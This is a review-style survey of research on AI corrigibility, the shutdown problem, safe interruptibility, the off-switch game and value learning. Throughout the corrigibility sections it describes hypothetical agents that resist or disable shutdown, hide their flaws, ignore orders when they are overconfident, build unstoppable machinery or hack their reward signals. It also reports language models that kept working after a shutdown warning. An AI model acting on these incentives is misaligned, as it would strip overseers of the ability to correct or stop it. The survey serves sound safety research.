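Programmers correct an ordinary program by stopping it and editing the code. The paper is about an agent capable enough to anticipate this. Suppose the programmers gave it the utility function U and now realize they should have given it a different one, V. If the agent lets them make the change, its future self will pursue V, and the outcome will score lower on U. An agent that maximizes U therefore has a reason to prevent the change, and perhaps to hide that it needs correcting. The same reasoning applies to switching it off. This holds even if the agent has no survival instinct and understands that its programmers meant something else.

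Under the paper's definition, a *corrigible* agent at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate them, it repairs or reports broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Soares and colleagues considered two obvious remedies and rejected both. A designer could add a penalty for deceiving people, but the agent would still gain from misleading them and would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception had missed. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A designer could also make the agent uncertain about its utility function. In their example, the agent's goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and it has to find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work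 better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because their protests would not change the formula it was following.

### Utility indifference

To make the problem small enough for mathematics, the authors reduced correction to a shutdown button and three steps. The agent takes an action *a*₁, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent, having seen which, takes a final action *a*₂. There are two utility functions. N covers normal operation and may contain mistakes, while S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U under which the agent

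1. shuts down if the programmers press the button;
2. has no incentive to keep them from pressing it;
3. has no incentive to press it itself or to make them press it;
4. builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise maximizes N.

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does, but the agent's incentives then depend on how N and S are scaled relative to each other. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 and that the programmers have an even chance of pressing the button. If shutting down scores 0, the agent expects 5, and it would give up 1 to disable the button because that leaves it with 9. If shutting down scores 20, the agent expects 15 and can get 20 by pressing the button itself or alarming the programmers into pressing it. Both incentives disappear only if shutting down scores exactly 10.

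A fixed score also goes out of date. An agent that wins the lottery can suddenly achieve more by N and acquires a reason to avoid shutdown. Armstrong's technique of *utility indifference* therefore adds a correction term *f* that depends on what the agent expects:

U = N if nobody presses the button, and S + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody does,

*f*(*a*₁) = E[N | no press, *a*₁] − E[S | press, *a*₁].

The first part of *f* adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from S. A press and no press are then worth the same to the agent, so it values any first action at E[N | no press, *a*₁]. After a press, *f* is a constant that the final action cannot change, so the agent follows S and shuts down. Before a press, it behaves exactly like an agent that pursues N and is certain that nobody will ever press the button. It will not give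 up any utility to change the chance of a press.

Soares and colleagues nevertheless judged that the construction fails. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that obeys shutdown commands takes longer to write, so the project is worth 9 under N with that feature and 10 without it. If somebody presses the button and the machinery keeps running, S gives −1,000. For software that ignores the button, the correction term is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the value after a press is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. Software that obeys it is worth 9 whether or not anybody presses the button. The agent therefore builds machinery that nobody can stop, because the correction removes its motive to keep the button working as well as its motive to fight it.

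The other failure involves a coin toss. N assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails, so an agent that only watches expects 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which makes E[N | no press] equal to 10, so the agent prefers to build the arm. It acts as if committing to shut itself down after bad news could prevent the bad news. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing damage after a disappointing result so that the programmers would press it.

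The authors thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem seemed harder because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly like an N-maximizer until the button is pressed cannot use any resources to preserve its ability to shut down. S is also hard to write. For example, it is unclear whether a system that is halfway through constructing a building should drop everything at once and endanger people nearby, or spend days taking the building apart. The paper offers no solution and suggests that one may require giving up utility maximization altogether.

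### Interruptions during learning

Armstrong's next paper on the problem, written with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, appeared in the refereed proceedings of the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which is separate from the four main conferences. The paper concerns what a learning agent learns from someone pressing its off button, which is a harder problem than installing the "big red button" for dangerous AI that newspapers wrote about.

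In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. The average reward for trying to fetch a box is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. Nobody intended to teach it this, but the robot experiences the operator's interventions as part of the task.

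Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. If π is the policy the agent has learned and ρ is the one it must follow during an interruption, such as "stop moving", then the agent behaves according to

INT(π)(*a* | *s*) = θI(*s*) ρ(*a* | *s*) + [1 − θI(*s*)] π(*a* | *s*).

I(*s*), between 0 and 1, is the chance that state *s* calls for an interruption, and θ is the chance that the interruption takes effect. θ has to start below 1, because an agent whose operator always stops it at the same place would never find out what lies beyond. It then rises toward 1. In one of the paper's schedules, θ = 1 − 1/log *t*, an attempted interruption would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A different constant would reduce that figure, but the agent would explore less.

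A policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of I and ρ, some schedule of θ rising to 1 lets the agent learn, in the long run, to choose as well as it would in a world without interruptions. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms keep an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, which earns reward *r* and leads to a new state *s*′, they move the estimate toward a target:

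- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum is over all actions available in *s*′;
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

In an example from the paper, an agent can collect 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or collect 1 by moving to a second state. There it can collect another 1, unless the operator forces it to take an action that gives no reward. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa learns from the actions the agent takes, including forced ones, so it comes to favor staying. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, so the value of moving stays at 2. The authors proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible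 and that Sarsa is not, but that Sarsa becomes so if its update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They also proved a weaker form of the result for an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

The result leaves out much of the 2015 problem. It assumes that the operator has written a correct reward function, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a button for cases where the goal is wrong. The guarantee holds only in the limit, and for Q-learning and Sarsa it requires that the agent can get from every state to every other, which excludes irreversible damage. An agent that learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again also has no reason to maintain its button or build one into other machines, which is the building-site problem in a new setting. Orseau and Armstrong raised the case of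 an interruption every night at 2 a.m. The agent ought to prepare for such an interruption, and that would need a different solution, perhaps a completely different one.

MIRI announced the work in *New paper* (2016) as a paper on "error-tolerant agent designs". Yudkowsky called it groundbreaking in his wiki entry *Interruptibility*, last edited in February 2017, but classed interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility. In December 2017, safe interruptibility reached the NIPS proceedings in a paper that extended it to several agents learning at the same time. In that setting, interrupting one agent can also change what the others experience and learn.

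### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) returned to uncertainty about the goal, which the 2015 paper had dismissed. Its four authors were all at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper was the basis for the off-switch talk at the 2017 AAAI workshop and appeared in the IJCAI proceedings later that year.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action, and it can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

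Suppose the robot gives the action a probability of 0.6 of being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is and never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving its switch alone and waiting, rather than acting at once or switching itself off.

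Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The result requires the robot to treat the human's choice as evidence about the action. If it treated her as a random event that stops it half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, half as much as acting, so it would act at once.

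Real people make mistakes. Suppose that the human makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. Now make the robot more confident, with a probability of 0.95 that the action is good. Acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot waits only for a human who errs less than 5% of the time. With equal stakes on both sides, it defers as long as the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong.

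People would sometimes want this. The authors give the example of a driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a very confident robot will also overrule a fairly reliable adult, and the outcome then depends on whether its confidence is justified. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the authors' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

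The paper assumes a particular pattern of human error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped that assumption as typically unrealistic and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extended the model to players who see only part of the situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also pointed out that the human is their robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

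### When the robot's model is wrong

Two 2017 papers examined what happens if the robot misunderstands what it is uncertain about. One, *Should Robots be Obedient?* by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, studied a robot that receives a series of orders and tries to infer the preferences behind them. If its model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that obeys every order, and better if the person sometimes errs. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that serve the person.

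An incorrect model can reverse this. Suppose a robot controls a heater with settings of 19, 21 and 23 degrees, and its model assumes that everyone wants the room either as warm or as cool as possible. Someone who asks for 21 degrees will never get it, because no preference in the model makes that the best setting. In the simulations, robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still learned what people wanted.

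Milli and colleagues therefore recommended richer models and a trial period. During the trial, the robot obeys every order, for example its first ten, and checks how often it would have obeyed if it had based each decision on that order alone. If that rate is too low, its model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. They thought that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should err on the side of obedience for now.

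Carey (2017) raised a harder objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's general model of a robot that learns what a person wants.) In Carey's game, the robot can take a modest action worth 1 or a bold one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the human knows which. There is also a one-in-ten chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to value the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error treats the bold action as worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so no order can dissuade it, and both are higher than the value of shutting down, so it ignores the off switch as well. One time in twenty, the robot has the error and the human loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, she loses on average whatever she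 does.

In terms of the earlier example, the faulty robot sees no chance that the action is bad, so it treats an order to stop as a human mistake. This is a numerical version of the case of the agent that drugs people. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can ask for the modest action and switch off any robot that does something else, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that knows about the hard-coding will, if it can, avoid the place where the button works. Carey tried rewarding it for shutting down, as in utility indifference. That helped when the detour left the robot worse off, but failed when the detour brought even a trivial gain.

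A defender of uncertainty could reply that the robot should also be uncertain about the sign, and the advice to build richer models suggests the same. Carey answered that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that might matter and reason about all of it without bugs, which would take far too much computation. He also objected to the trial period, because a robot that confuses two actions might predict every order correctly and then carry out the wrong one.

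Carey preferred a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately from the rest of the system. Such a module works only if the rest of the system has no incentive to remove it, which is close to the problem that the 2015 workshop paper could not solve. He thought the module was feasible within the Berkeley framework but left the design to others. His objection remains strong because people need an off switch most when the design is wrong, and the off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are right. The robot's uncertainty is still useful against mistakes that designers anticipate.

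### What changed on the way to refereed venues

"Corrigibility" (2015) called for an agent that accepts correction of a mistaken goal, tells the truth, repairs its safeguards and passes them on to whatever it builds. "Safely Interruptible Agents", the UAI paper, kept only the requirement that the agent should not learn to avoid or seek interruptions, and assumed that its goal was correct. "The Off-Switch Game" kept the doubt about the goal, but modelled it as an unknown number about which the robot has accurate beliefs. The agents in the two later papers do not build other agents or repair anything.

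In exchange, both papers had positive theorems, while the 2015 paper had none that covered its full list of requirements. They also stated their results in terms that researchers with no interest in superintelligence could use. Q-learning and Sarsa are textbook algorithms, and the off-switch theorem relies on a familiar fact in decision theory, that free information never hurts someone who uses it well.

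The problem probably narrowed because researchers chose versions of it that they could solve, and solved problems are easier to publish. Refereeing alone doesn't explain the change. Armstrong is the only author that any two of the three papers share, and the Berkeley group had its own approach from the start. Its paper was already about a simple game with one human and one robot when it appeared at a workshop, before it was published at IJCAI.

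### The shutdown problem in 2025 and 2026

Later authors have continued to measure their proposals against the 2015 requirements. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) took its definition of corrigibility from the workshop paper, and *ShutdownMod* (2026), on testing how AI agents respond to shutdown, cites it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to make any goal corrigible, and claims to meet four of the five requirements, with an extension for the one about building new agents. It criticizes the off-switch approach for needing an agent that already tries to maximize a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that no agent that maximizes a single stream of reward can meet all five requirements across a certain class of environments. The two papers'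 claims may be compatible, since that class includes environments where the agent can tamper with its own reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that a robot cannot become certain which of two goals a person has by watching an action that is equally sensible under both, however rational the person is.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley states the problem more briefly. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His version omits honesty and the repair of safeguards. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, narrows the problem further, to agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and replaces the button with a request. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent about to do terrible harm perhaps ought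 to encourage people to stop it.

Thorstad doubts that the shutdown problem is as hard as the people who posed it believe. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by running than by shutting down will keep people from pressing the button. Thorstad replies that a request changes what the agent knows. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so an agent that cares about human preferences would comply. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning. Carey's sign error is a problem for it, because a robot with the wrong goal may understand the request and still have no reason to comply. Thorstad accepts that his reply fails for agents with little concern for human preferences, but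 he thinks that people who predict such agents have not yet made their case. He considers the existing tests of language models, in which a few systems kept working despite a shutdown warning, too limited to settle the question.

Thorstad also objects to how much one remedy gives up. Thornley and others have trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives, while still doing as well as possible in whatever time they have. Such an agent might be able to collect coins for two steps or extend the game to five. It will choose at random, even if the extra steps would bring in a thousand coins. "Corrigibility" had asked how much of its ordinary work a machine should give up to stay correctable, and Thorstad answers that it depends on how likely the machine is to resist correction.

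## Learning what people want: value alignment papers at AAAI, NIPS and IJCAI

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with a probability that its action is good for the human, but the game does not specify where that probability comes from. Several papers at AAAI, NIPS and IJCAI in 2016 and 2017 proposed answers. A machine could watch what people do, ask them to compare results, or treat the reward function they wrote as evidence of what they meant.

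### The value learning problem

Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* begins with a superintelligent system told to cure cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. That goal doesn't limit how the system obtains laboratories or test subjects. Like the agent in the corrigibility paper, the system might understand what its designers meant and still not do it, as Soares wrote in the abstract that the University of Oxford published for the IJCAI-16 workshop.

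Soares therefore discussed systems that learn what to value. In *inductive value learning*, people label examples as good or bad and the system generalizes from the labels. But a set of examples usually fits more than one rule. A cleaning robot that has seen only tidy rooms labeled "good" might conclude that rooms should be free of dirt, or that its camera should not detect any. The system could instead model its operators' preferences and act on them. However, operators understand their own goals poorly, and *The Value Learning Problem* also warns of moral hazard if a small group controlled such a system.

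MIRI's *New report* (2015) had announced an earlier version of the paper as the last of six reports on the institute's research agenda. The paper mostly raises questions. At the 2016 AAAI workshop, Kaj Sotala raised another, about how to define human values. According to MIRI's summary of his paper, nobody has a satisfactory definition, and the standard concept of preference is inadequate. Drawing on research into emotion and moral psychology, he proposed defining values as a kind of mental representation. The refereed papers mostly do not address his objection. They assume that a person has a reward function and examine how a machine could find it.

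### Preferences of people who make mistakes

The usual starting point is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's reward function from their behavior. To do this, most algorithms assume that people choose the best action, apart from some random noise. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit would then appear to value smoking.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) built two common failings into its model of a person. The paper, partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, appeared at AAAI in 2016. One failing is a false belief, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. The other is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* days away counts for, say, 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. A person who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. If the same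 choice is 30 days away, the $100 feels like $100/31 ≈ $3.23 and the $110 like $110/32 ≈ $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

In the paper's example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe for lunch, which leads past a donut store, and ends up eating donuts. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. An algorithm that allows only for noise would treat Beth's detour as a mistake, while one that allows for temptation would treat it as evidence that she prefers the cafe and knows her own weakness.

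The algorithm considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise. It calculates how likely each of them would be to take the observed route and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) P(person).

Evans and colleagues compared the results with volunteers' judgments. When volunteers explained single episodes in their own words, they mostly gave the explanations that scored best in the model. In another test, the observed person ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long way round. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts. The new model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, and 54% of 50 volunteers chose the cafe. With a margin of error of 7 points, the volunteers may have been evenly split. The agreement is useful because it suggests that the same evidence is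 ambiguous for both people and the model, but it doesn't establish that either is right. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard of comparison than human guesses about other people.

The method also needs a list of biases in advance, and an unlisted one would again be mistaken for a preference. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports that the problem eases somewhat for yes-or-no decisions, where preferences are easier to identify when the person is less sure of the facts, even if the person decides imperfectly. For example, a doctor reveals little by treating patients who certainly have a disease, but if she consistently treats at a 20% chance of disease, she reveals that she considers a missed case at least four times as bad as a needless treatment.

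### A game between a human and a robot

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the NIPS paper behind the off-switch game, identified two problems with having a robot simply observe people and adopt their reward function. The first is that a robot that did this with someone who wants coffee in the morning would come to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximizing reward *for the human*. The second problem is harder to fix. A robot learns poorly by watching someone who has no reason to teach, because a person who makes coffee efficiently never shows it where the spare beans are or what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate.

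Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) therefore treats the problem as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward,

R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ),

where *s* is the state and *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the two actions. θ stands for what the human wants. She knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, and no designer has to add either as a separate goal.

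In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. If they make *p* paperclips and *q* staples, the reward is θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

If θ = 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, for a reward of 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot learns from this only that θ is below 0.5. Its best response is to act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, for a reward of 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her reward is 1, and the robot infers that she cares about both and makes 50 of each, for a reward of 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

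By the same calculation, behaving as an expert yields a total reward of 92(1 − θ), while teaching by making one of each yields 51. The two are equal at θ = 41/92. By symmetry, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), whereas an expert does so only at exactly 0.5.

The best demonstration is therefore not always the best performance, and people have reason to depart from the expert behavior that an algorithm assumes of them. The theorem is only that such games exist. In this game the effect is small on average: if every value of θ is equally likely, expert behavior earns 69 and teaching adds about 0.27.

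The difference between expert and instructive demonstrations was clearer in a simulation in which the robot had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive route passed through both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, instructive routes did better on every measure. However, programs played both the human and the robot, and real people may not teach the way an algorithm recommends.

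Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the two players can play optimally while tracking only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. Finding the best strategies therefore takes much less computation than in most games with hidden information, though it still takes a lot. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation further and dropped the requirement that the human be rational.

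Coordination is a harder problem. The best pair of strategies depends on the human and the robot agreeing on it beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it clearly infeasible to program both. A robot that mistakes a lesson for a performance, or the reverse, will draw the wrong conclusion.

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind noted in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (2016) that most of the papers on long-term safety that year were about inverse reinforcement learning. She thought the approach was promising but hoped for more variety at the next conference.

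### When the reward signal is wrong

CIRL assumes that the robot sees the human's actions correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) dropped that kind of assumption. A shorter version appeared in the AI and Autonomy track at IJCAI-17. One of the paper's examples is a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. Another is a real program that played a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race.

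Each state in their model has a *true* reward and an *observed* reward, both between 0 and 1. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, and the agent sees only the observed reward. Its failure is measured by *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows everything.

If there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can be sure of doing well. Every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, so 0.9 becomes 0.1, and the corruption function changes so that every observation stays the same. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its rewards per step in the two add up to 1. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but it cannot rule out that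 the reward for baking cakes is the false one instead.

The result is unsurprising, as Everitt and colleagues said, because it removes every link between what the agent sees and what is true. Their next theorem is more worrying. It assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that good states are plentiful, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even so, an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximize the *true* reward can end up with nearly the maximum regret. It learns about each state only while in that state, so it gets no evidence that a state's observed reward is too high.

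One remedy, which the paper calls decoupled feedback, is to let the agent learn about a state from other states. Suppose there are two states with observed rewards of 0 and 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent can rule out only that the true rewards are 1 and 0, since both states would have to be corrupt. But if each state provides evidence about both rewards and the evidence agrees, the agent can be sure of them, because any other answer would also require two corrupt states. In general, with at most *q* corrupt states, an agent can learn every reward if it can observe each state from a safe state or from more than 2*q* states. With three corrupt states, observing from seven is enough, since at least four of them give the right answer.

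This condition favored some methods over others. A human supervisor can evaluate any situation while the robot is safely back in the laboratory, and stories can describe almost any situation wherever the robot is. CIRL does less well, because a person's action gives information mainly about the states within reach. Researchers had disagreed about this in conversations at conferences, with some arguing that a CIRL agent is safe because it has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence. Everitt and colleagues answered with a case in which the robot always misreads the human's action in one state, concludes that she likes that state, and stays there forever. They conceded that the case was somewhat contrived and that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

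The guarantee covers faults that depend on where the robot is. A supervisor with a mistaken opinion would give the same wrong evaluation everywhere, so counting votes would not expose the error.

When better evidence is too hard to get, the paper proposes that the agent choose at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, rather than take the highest. This adapts the quantilizers that Jessica Taylor had presented in Phoenix. With 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, the recommended threshold is about 0.968, and under the paper's assumptions at least 32 states exceed it. The agent then has at least a 31/32 chance of choosing an uncorrupted state and loses about 0.06 in reward per step. If high-reward states are rare, the corrupt state makes up a larger share of the candidates, so the agent is more likely to choose it.

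### Learning from comparisons

Careful human evaluation takes time, and an agent may need thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 NIPS paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind reduced the evaluation needed to a practical amount. People watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They did not have to demonstrate the task, write a reward function or give scores.

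A neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices. It gives a predicted reward to every moment in a clip, and the total for the clip determines how likely a person is to prefer it:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)],

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the totals. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with a difference in points giving the chance of a win. If the totals are 3 and 1, people should choose the first clip 88% of the time. Since people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer, the team assumed that one response in ten is random, which lowers the figure to 84%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

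Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using the predicted rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behavior, usually those on which several versions of the reward model disagree, and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model learns from the answers, which changes the rewards the agent is pursuing.

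The first tests used tasks that already had a reward function, which the team hid from the agent and used only for scoring. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always answered correctly, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward function rewarded behavior that usually leads to success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient.

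Seven Atari games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each. In the car-racing game Enduro, their feedback produced better results than the true reward did, because they rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The method works only if people can tell good behavior from bad in the clips they see.

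Most of the people giving feedback were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They spent three to five seconds on each comparison and between half an hour and five hours in total. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated costs of about $36 for labor at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

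The method could also teach behavior for which nobody had a reward function. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so this test doesn't show what an untrained person could achieve.

In another experiment, people made all their comparisons at the start of training, and the agents performed badly. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had been trained on clips of clumsy early play, which looked nothing like the agent's later behavior. Continued feedback lets people correct such errors as they arise, if they notice them.

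### The written reward as evidence

Most designers do write a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), also at NIPS, examines what a robot should learn from it. In the paper's example, Alice is building a robot that will drive to a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, so her reward function favors reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot is used, it encounters lava. Her function was never meant to evaluate lava and gives it an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it.

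The paper's proposal is to treat the written function as evidence about what Alice wants, gathered in the environment she had in mind. She probably wrote something that works well there. Formally,

P(*w̃* | *w**, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β E[*w** · φ(ξ)]),

where *w̃* is the written reward, called the *proxy*, *w** is the true one, and *M̃* is the training environment. ξ is the route the robot takes when it pursues the proxy in that environment, φ(ξ) counts what it meets on the way, and β says how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the robot's belief about the true reward once it has seen the proxy:

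P(*w** | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w̃* | *w**, *M̃*) P(*w**).

For example, suppose β = 1 and Alice could have written either a function that leads the robot along the dirt or one that leads it over the grass. The route she prefers is worth 8 to her, and the other is worth 6. She writes the dirt function with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶) = 0.88 if she prefers dirt, and writes it by mistake with probability 0.12 if she prefers grass. A robot that began with even odds and was given the dirt function is now 88% sure that she prefers dirt.

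Lava, by contrast, was absent from training, so Alice would have written the same function whether she hated it, loved it or didn't care. The proxy therefore gives the robot no information about her preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners take it to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

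A robot can be uncertain about the value of lava and still cross it. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, its average value is 0, so a robot that acts on the average, as in the office-supply game, will cross it to save time. To prevent this, the paper adds risk-averse planning, which makes the robot avoid states whose value is uncertain. In simulations, this did much better than taking the proxy literally.

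It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree. The literal robot went to cells that only one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious robot went to cells that both identified.

In *Deep Safety* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), a report on the conference, Krakovna called the results encouraging but doubted that they would carry over to complex settings, where disagreements between sensors might be much harder to notice. The same caution would also make the robot avoid anything new, "whether it be lava or gold", which is a serious drawback for a robot meant to be useful in unfamiliar places. It could ask a person, as the paper suggests, but if it asked about everything new, the person might as well control it directly.

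Carey's faulty robot was certain of a reward with the wrong sign. The robot in this design is partly protected against errors in the reward, because it does not rely on the written value of anything that never came up in training. The robot still needs the right list of possible rewards and a correct description of the training environment, and a programmer can get those wrong too.

### The Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop

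Value alignment had its own NIPS workshop on December 9, 2017, in Long Beach. Hadfield-Menell and Dragan organized it with Jacob Steinhardt, David Duvenaud and David Krueger. The description in NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* begins by comparing AI systems to people, whose incentives often differ from those of the people they work for. It has three themes: learning complex rewards from human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and coping with the limited rationality and information of both machines and their users. Krakovna saw the workshop as a version of the earlier Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshops with more emphasis on the long term.

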